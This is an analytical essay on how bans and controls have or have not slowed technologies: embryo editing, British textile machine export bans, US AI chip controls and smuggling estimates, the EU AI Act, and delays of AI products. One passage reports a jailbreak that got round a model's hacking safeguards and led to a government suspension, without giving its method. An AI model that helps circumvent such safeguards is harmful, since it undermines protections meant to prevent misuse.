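Bootstrap Bio had the most specific plan to leave the United States. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, cites a Bloomberg report that the company might start pregnancies in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it could avoid American rules. The company ran out of money before it could carry out the plan. In October 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that its chief executive, Chase Denecke, had told the Financial Times that the company had raised some money but could not raise more. He expected the first customers to be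 parents who would travel to countries with loose rules on fertility treatment, but few investors understood the technology or how it would earn money.

Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, argued over where it should operate. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Tie dated the closure to March 2026, though Ifeng's account implies that work had stopped months earlier. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised to operate "exclusively in the United States" under an independent ethics board. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) reports that the company's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos with inherited diseases and test whether their tools can correct the mutation. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause.

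The company Preventive has raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI head Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, reported that it was working towards the birth of an edited child. Long told KQED that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Business Standard (2025) says only that the Emirates permits research in this area, which would not necessarily cover a pregnancy. Preventive says it won't begin human trials until it has established safety.

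No company had announced a pregnancy by late October 2026, and press accounts mention no regulatory action against any of the four. American regulators had little to act on while the work stayed in the laboratory.

So far, permissive countries have attracted plans but no known births. This is weak evidence against relocation, because neither of the two companies that closed had announced a scientific breakthrough and none of the four claims to have a safe treatment to take abroad. Still, bans at home seem to have made moving less attractive, since a company that moves its laboratory to Honduras may still need American investors and patients. Hysolli said that uncertainty about regulation may discourage investment, and a partner at the venture fund LongGame cited ethics as his reason for not investing.

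A related technique, mitochondrial replacement, did move abroad once it was ready. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, and a mother can pass on faults in it. The technique puts the nucleus from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The American budget clause blocks this too. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced that a boy had been born after his team prepared an embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA told him in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. Britain had legalised it under licence in 2015. In 2025, doctors there reported eight births.

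The first birth required only one family, one doctor and one country with loose rules. It did not create an industry, and Britain's licensed programme has since produced far better evidence on how the children fare. NPR quotes the law professor Alta Charo as fearing "genome-editing tourism", and Zhang's case suggests she is right to expect some if embryo editing begins to work.

### Why so few people have tried

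Most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on without editing, because a clinic can test their embryos and implant one without the mutation. If one parent carries a single copy of a harmful dominant gene, each embryo has a 50 percent chance of not inheriting it. The chance that at least one of n embryos is healthy is therefore 1 − (1/2)^n, or 94 percent for four embryos. But testing doesn't work for everyone. NPR interviewed a woman with a mutation that causes bowel cancer. After several rounds of treatment, she and her husband had one healthy embryo, which they lost to a miscarriage. They have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos.

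For parents who know their risk, the main alternative to embryo editing is embryo testing. Nucleus Genomics already sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics, and it funds editing research at Columbia University with the aim of offering editing too. Supporters of editing instead compare its hoped-for price of about $5,000 an embryo with gene therapies that can cost $2 million a patient.

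States have even less reason to hurry. A government that edited embryos for military advantage would have to wait about twenty years for them to become adults, and it couldn't copy those adults as it could brain emulations. So no country has had to worry that a rival would soon pull ahead by editing embryos.

The law can control the use of edited embryos through fertility clinics. Starting a pregnancy with one takes eggs, an embryologist and a doctor willing to transfer it, and in most rich countries the embryologist and doctor could lose their licences. Licensing deters respectable doctors but is less effective at catching a determined one, because an edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope. He Jiankui used forged papers to get around this control, and the authorities acted only when his work became public.

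Moral aversion helps to explain why the bans passed, and it still keeps some investors away. That aversion may depend heavily on fear for the child's safety. Many doctors and ethicists opposed in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and the opposition weakened as healthy children grew up. A healthy edited child could weaken opposition to gene editing in the same way, but Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR he worries that a company could hurry, make a mistake and set the whole field back.

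Some supporters also want to raise intelligence. Lovell-Badge considers such plans unsound. Thousands of genes influence intelligence, each with a tiny effect, so changing a few would achieve little. If someone did find a way, embryo testing would no longer be an adequate substitute, and parents with no inherited disease to avoid would have a reason to travel.

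## Export bans: British textile machines and AI chips

An export ban is meant to keep a technology from foreign rivals while leaving it unrestricted at home. Britain banned exports of textile machines until 1843, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. Neither government wanted to slow its own industry, so the relevant measure is how much the restrictions delayed foreign competitors.

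### How British machines got out

In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and by the 1780s a recruiter risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire in 1771. In the 1770s and 1780s Parliament also banned exports of textile machines, and then of equipment for working metal, glass, pottery and leather.

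In *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement. He found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

Skilled workers took the most useful knowledge with them when they emigrated. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had copies of Arkwright's machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, built spinning machines in what is now Belgium, according to the textbook *A History of Western Society*. Jeremy quotes a cutler, Samuel Mearbeck, whom customs officers in Boston asked how he had left England with his tools without taking a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

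Machines also left Britain illegally. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. Others shipped machines in pieces. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they used the coastal trade between British ports as cover, and seizing a few parts did little to stop them. Britain also had few people abroad to look for offenders. One of them, the consul in Philadelphia, once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

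Drawings were even harder to stop, and a foreigner could pay to read the specification of a British patent. As machine tools improved, drawings and hardware came to matter more and individual craftsmen less, but Britain was slow to adjust its policy.

Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many industrialists complained the ban lost them customers and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. A customs official named Deane told Parliament in 1824 that people evaded the law in "numberless instances", and he still thought so seventeen years later. By then the law covered old, clumsy machines but not valuable new ones. Parliament repealed it in 1843.

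### Did the British bans delay anyone?

Arkwright's system reached the Rhineland in about 1784, when a merchant opened a mill near Düsseldorf and named it Cromford after the original. It reached Rhode Island in 1790. The lags were about 13 and 19 years, so the bans can't have delayed this machine by more than that in either place.

The export bans probably caused much less than the full delay. The United States spent eight of those years fighting for independence and could buy British cloth afterwards. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* concludes that markets, technical constraints and government policy together set the timing in the Philadelphia region. His later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton machinery. Mill owners would have guarded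 their methods even without a law. Foreign buyers also had to adapt the machines to local conditions, which took time whether or not the machines arrived legally.

The law may have gained Britain a few years when only a handful of people understood each machine, but it had much less effect once thousands did. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019) describes hundreds of lacemakers who moved to northern France, mainly Calais, where they could sell to French customers without paying duties. The first of them left eight years before emigration became legal.

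### Why chips are easier to control

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send China the fastest AI chips and many of the machines for making them. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the rules also limit how Americans may help Chinese chipmakers, which resembles the old British ban on recruiting artisans.

A competent workshop could copy a spinning jenny but not an advanced chip, even with the full design. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines contain thousands of parts, many from other countries. The United States can therefore block a rival by controlling a few suppliers, and foreign companies usually comply because they fear American penalties. Chips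 also become outdated quickly, so smugglers have to keep finding new ones.

The controls do much less to stop ideas. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them are staying there to work. Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, without anything being shipped to them.

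### Four years of changing rules

Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = S × b

Here S is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

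Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and its successor, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368 but very fast memory. This chip is poor for training models. It is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk.

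| Date | Change in US rules | Legal options left to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Extended to the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Extended to the H20 | Renting Nvidia chips in other countries |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | H20, until Beijing restricted imports |
| January 2026 | H200 applications judged case by case | H200, if Beijing let it in |
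| November 2026 | Licence needed to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Small rentals |

President Trump reversed the direction of US policy in December 2025 when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, including a cap on shipments at half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, testing by an outside laboratory, and a 25 percent US tariff.

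China then blocked most of the chips itself, to push its companies to use domestic ones. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At a rough price of $27,000 each, that is only about 90,000 chips, so the Hong Kong figure either includes many chips sold earlier or is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

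Renting chips was a much larger gap in the controls. The 2023 rule forbade sending chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not plainly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to give Chinese technology companies the use of American chips there.

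The rule of November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere abroad will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also covers chips already installed. Operators that already rent to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This could matter because Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance are such companies and also build advanced models.

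The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and asked Congress for a law to cover it.

Enforcement is still limited, though it is growing. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the United States had eight export-control officers stationed around the world in 2025 and expected 20 by the end of 2026. According to an indictment, one of these officers visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check on Nvidia-powered servers and saw dummy servers with labels peeled from the real ones.

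### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers count chips in "H100-equivalents", a measure of how many H100s would do the same number of operations a second. ChinaTalk's April estimate divided China's supply as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
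| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million, or roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from what Chinese models would need and got nearly the same number. Their newest figures put rented chips at about a fifth of China's supply, compared with more than a third in April, which shows how rough these estimates are.

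Smuggled chips are the hardest for outsiders to count. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). The researchers listed alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false claims and chips that never arrived, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. They then made a second estimate by multiplying the number of Chinese black-market dealers by the volume each might sell, and combined the two.

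The estimated number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. The listed cases imply about 350,000 chips before any discount if journalists and prosecutors find 80 percent of those smuggled, and 2.8 million if they find 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the list, and neither has yet been proven in court. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China.

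Other estimates are in the same range, but they are not independent. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. CNAS (2025) calculated that these would make up about 10 percent of China's capacity for training models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model of the black market.

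Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. Smuggling was therefore almost certainly large, though the exact total is unknown.

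The Institute for Progress, the source of the most widely quoted figures for 2026, estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, 24 percent of them rented and 22 percent smuggled. Before the November rule, it expected China to have 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute has an interest in these estimates because it campaigns for tighter controls, which ChinaTalk also supports. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips. Chinese companies have reason to hide smuggled chips and to exaggerate what their own chips can do.

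Despite these interests, the evidence consistently indicates that China still depends heavily on American chip designs. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites company disclosures indicating that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025. More recently, a former OpenAI researcher found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. If the method is sound, the developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, because the United States has never approved Blackwell sales to China.

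### The gap between the models

The Institute for Progress estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. In the same study, it estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training as China, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

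The controls did not cause all of that sixteenfold difference. *United States vs China*, an investor report (Heffernan, 2026), cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for China's. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so the controls may have caused some of this gap too. But even with free trade, American companies would probably have had several times as many chips as Chinese companies.

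Heffernan also reports the institute's calculation that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. A simple formula makes the assumption behind the 13 months visible. If R is the ratio of computing power and g is the factor by which effective computing power grows each year, counting both new chips and better methods, the lead in months is

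L = 12 · ln(R) / ln(g)

If R is 16, a lead of 13 months implies that g is about 13. Because growth is so fast, even a large chip shortage causes a delay of only months.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the November rule's possible effect. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a third of the computing power available for China's most advanced models. Losing all the rented chips would multiply R by 1.5 and add about two months to the lead, much less than the six months in the title. But this simple version of the formula treats China's chips as one shared pool, and some laboratories depend on rented chips far more than others. A person familiar with Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, told reporters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than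 a year.

Early reports may overstate the delay caused by the rule. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the rule. But Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and the rule only took effect on the 19th, so the model was probably already running late. Tencent's president has said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He may be right, but a company has an incentive to blame Washington when it warns investors about slower progress.

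The rule may do little to slow AI worldwide. Mint expects data centres in Malaysia to look for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. The chips would keep running, and an American company might use them to train a model sooner.

### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

Supporters argue that the controls gain time because China can't yet make enough good chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, says that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, is probably stuck with an older manufacturing process. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making an older type of this memory, but only about a fifth of its output works, according to *America's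 new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times.

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said this for years, and British machine-builders made a very similar argument in the 1820s. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and says scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Huawei alone has supplied about 1.25 million AI chips since early 2024, and in September 2026 it said its next training chip would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule.

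The controls may not have caused the growth in production that followed them. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, and demand for AI chips has risen sharply worldwide since 2022. China's response to the H20 and H200 is more informative. When the United States allowed their sale, China turned them away even though its own developers wanted them, so it now seems willing to protect its chipmakers whatever the United States does. The American controls may have strengthened that policy, but it continued after they were relaxed.

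Both arguments can be right. Epoch AI forecasts that Chinese output will grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment matter most here, because a ban on chips alone would shield Chinese chipmakers from competition without limiting their production. Britain faced that problem when its skilled workers could leave and build the banned machines abroad.

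Evidence from the next two years could help separate the two effects. If Huawei reaches, say, 10 percent of Nvidia's output by 2028 without foreign memory, the forecasts used to argue that the bans gain time will have been badly wrong. If working memory chips remain scarce, Chinese companies will have had a reason to replace Nvidia but too few of those chips to do it.

The February 2027 deadline also allows a comparison between Chinese laboratories. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot and Zhipu have fewer. If the smaller laboratories slow down sharply and the larger ones don't, the rental rule is a likely cause. Other causes will be hard to rule out, because the smaller companies are also short of money, and American developers began blocking some of their distillation at about the same time.

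## Rules on releasing and using AI systems

Chip controls restrict what goes into an AI model, while other laws govern how a company may release and use the finished model. Most of these laws require the company to publish or report something, and only a few let an official keep a product off the market. So far the best-documented delays have come from privacy law, competition law and one American order in June 2026, and laws written specifically for AI have caused much less delay.

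### What companies must disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest scope, with separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and for the products that companies build from them. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, explain the model's limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

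The law presumes such a risk in any model that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Under *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must also test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Once the developer has completed the required paperwork, it can release the model without anyone's approval, whereas a drug company must wait for approval from the FDA and a seed company from the Commission.

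These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

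Labelling duties took effect on the same day. Chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-made content must carry a mark that software can detect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Duties like these require small changes to a product but give a company little reason not to release it.

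The main American state laws on advanced models also rely on disclosure and don't let officials block a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

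Legislators in both states had wanted stricter rules. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final version.

Illinois regulates particular uses. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. (Utah and Idaho have passed laws of a different kind, which deny AI systems legal personhood.)

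### What can stop a release

Illinois also bans AI therapy outright. Since August 2025, no company may offer it in the state, and licensed therapists may use AI only for supporting work such as scheduling and notes. The makers of a therapy app called Ash blocked users in Illinois and complained that the law doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. If they are right, people in Illinois can still discuss depression with chatbots that weren't designed for therapy.

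The EU has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2025. They include harmful manipulation, social scoring, and using software to infer employees' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

The strongest European power over general-purpose models is the European Commission's power under *Article 93* to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can first examine the model under *Article 92*, appointing outside experts and demanding access to source code. But it has to identify a particular model and build a case, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any of these measures. The power is better suited to recalling a model than to delaying its release, because the model will normally be on sale before the case begins.

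Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems are closer to the licensing of drugs and reactors. They cover AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and border control, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before it can sell such a system, a company must show that it manages risks, checks the quality of its data, keeps logs and provides for human oversight.

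These rules have not delayed anything directly, because the EU postponed them. The technical standards for complying with them were late, so the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until the standards were ready, by at most 16 months for the sensitive areas and 12 months for regulated products. An amending law in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Companies can keep selling AI systems while the standards are unfinished, whereas in 1999 five governments blocked new GM crops until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them.

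The postponement also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before the rules begin, because a system already on sale by then is generally exempt unless its maker changes it significantly. Most AI products face no such rules. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would have no new requirements.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The United States made the most abrupt interruption of a leading model, using the export-control powers it also applies to chips. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. On 12 June the government directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to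 suspend access* (2026) says that the company could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for every customer.

The order therefore caused the suspension, although it formally covered only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model. The Commerce Department imposed the restriction in a private letter and had not published a standard that the model had failed.

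The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that applying the same test to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if no developer can rule out every jailbreak, as it suspects, a rule against any jailbreak would amount to a ban on release.

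The Commerce Department eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, so the public lost Fable for 19 days. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that, in return, the company promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models. It also reports doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model.

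The episode affected at least one other company. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners that the administration had approved, which the government had requested but not ordered. An informal request from an agency that has just shut down a competitor's product may delay a release about as effectively as a statute, and the delay is harder to measure because a request leaves much less of a record.

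### Products that reached Europe late

AI companies have held back several products from the EU and blamed its laws. These are among the clearest cases:

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy law |
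| Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded EU users | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

The privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted what companies may do with personal data since 2018. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors. None of the five delays was blamed on the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect when most of these products came out.

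The evidence for a legal cause is strongest for Bard and Meta AI, because a regulator intervened in both cases. In June 2023, Ireland's data protection authority said Google had not provided the privacy assessment it needed. Google launched a month later with extra privacy controls. In June 2024, the same authority asked Meta to stop its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta complied, and said that without such data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant.

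The effect of Apple's five-month delay is more doubtful. Apple Intelligence worked only in American English at first. The French, German, Italian and Spanish versions arrived worldwide on 31 March 2025, the same day Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in Europe, so a French speaker in Montreal waited as long as one in Paris. The Digital Markets Act therefore probably delayed most Europeans little or not at all, whatever Apple said about it. It mainly delayed those who were happy to use their phones in English.

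Companies also benefit from blaming the law, since a popular product that Europeans can't have puts pressure on the EU to relax the rules. The list overrepresents delays, because many AI products reached Europe on the same day as everywhere else, and companies don't put out press releases to say that a launch wasn't delayed.

### Italy's ban and the missing apps

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, a form people could use to refuse to have their data used in training, and an age check.

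In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people share code. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

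The estimate is based on only two working days. The recovery may have happened because programmers regained access through a foreign connection, or because they went back to working without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky later analyzed daily data on more than 36,000 users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and got different results. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

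The first paper's 50 percent is therefore a poor guide to what Italy lost. The evidence of evasion is more solid. When one country bans an online service that its neighbours allow, users can get around the ban by installing some software. Britain's ban on exporting textile machines was harder to evade, because smugglers had to find a ship.

GDPR's effect on smartphone apps seems to have lasted much longer. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

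Janssen and colleagues worried more about the drop in launches than about abandoned apps, which are often no great loss because most apps have hardly any users. Developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed, so a market with half as many launches also loses some of the successes. To estimate that loss, they modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one. They compared the market's long-run state with and without GDPR and concluded that the law cut the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

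That figure leaves out any benefit from better privacy. It also relies heavily on timing, because GDPR applied to any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer lived, and so few apps were clearly exempt and could serve as a comparison. Google also tightened its own requirements for apps in 2018, which could have removed some of the same neglected products. But a gradual decline in demand can't easily explain a sudden halving of launches. The missing apps can't be named, like Peltzman's missing drugs, but the evidence for them is stronger than the lack of names suggests.

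The parallel with AI is closest for small developers. A fixed compliance cost matters a great deal to someone writing an app alone but very little to a company that spends billions on a model. If the AI Act has a similar effect, it will probably first affect start-ups selling high-risk products after December 2027, and hardly affect the leading laboratories at all.

### Old rules as a bottleneck

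Rules that have nothing to do with AI may limit its economic effect more than the AI Act does. The economist Eli Dourado argued this in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). He noted that American productivity had grown slowly through most of the computer and smartphone era, and expected AI to disappoint in the same way because the largest sectors of the economy have problems that software can't solve.

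In housing, the obstacle is mostly getting permission to build. Better software can't change the zoning of the land, even if it can design a block of flats in an afternoon. Dourado thinks permits and politics also hold back energy and transport projects more than a lack of good designs does. In medicine, he cites figures showing that the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 per patient to $500,000. At that price, a trial with 1,000 patients costs $500 million, however cheaply a computer found the drug. He blames most of the increase on the industry's own dysfunction, so regulation is only part of the problem in medicine.

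AI can transform media without anyone's permission, but Dourado estimates that media makes up perhaps 2 percent of the world economy. If AI doubled the value of everything the sector produced, the world would see a one-time gain of 2 percent.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He responds to forecasts that AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year, doubling it in under three years. China has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods, but it was catching up with richer countries. Hammond doubts that existing institutions could survive growth several times faster than that in an already rich economy. He argues that if growth did overcome the regulatory obstacles, it would mean "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime.

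Most of Hammond's essay is about economic theory, especially diminishing returns and the limits of what people can consume. He makes the point about institutions in one passage and doesn't test it sector by sector. He also expects AI to speed up growth considerably. His essay is better evidence against 30 percent growth than for the view that regulation will make AI unimportant.

Dourado's argument is more specific and has more obvious exceptions. AI could make trials cheaper, for instance by finding suitable patients or handling the paperwork. Regulators can also relax rules when the benefit is clear, as the FDA did in the 1970s with its hold on new heart drugs. And the AI industry may itself become a large sector. The biggest American technology companies are projected to spend the equivalent of more than 2 percent of American GDP on AI in 2026, and that spending doesn't depend on reforming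 housing or medicine.

A more basic reply is that sector rules restrict the use of AI but not its development. A hospital regulator can keep an AI doctor away from patients for ten years while the laboratory that made it trains several better ones. Someone who worries about the dangers of very capable AI, or hopes for its scientific discoveries, may therefore care little whether estate agents use it. On this view, slow adoption could even be misleading, because economic statistics would change little while AI kept becoming more capable.

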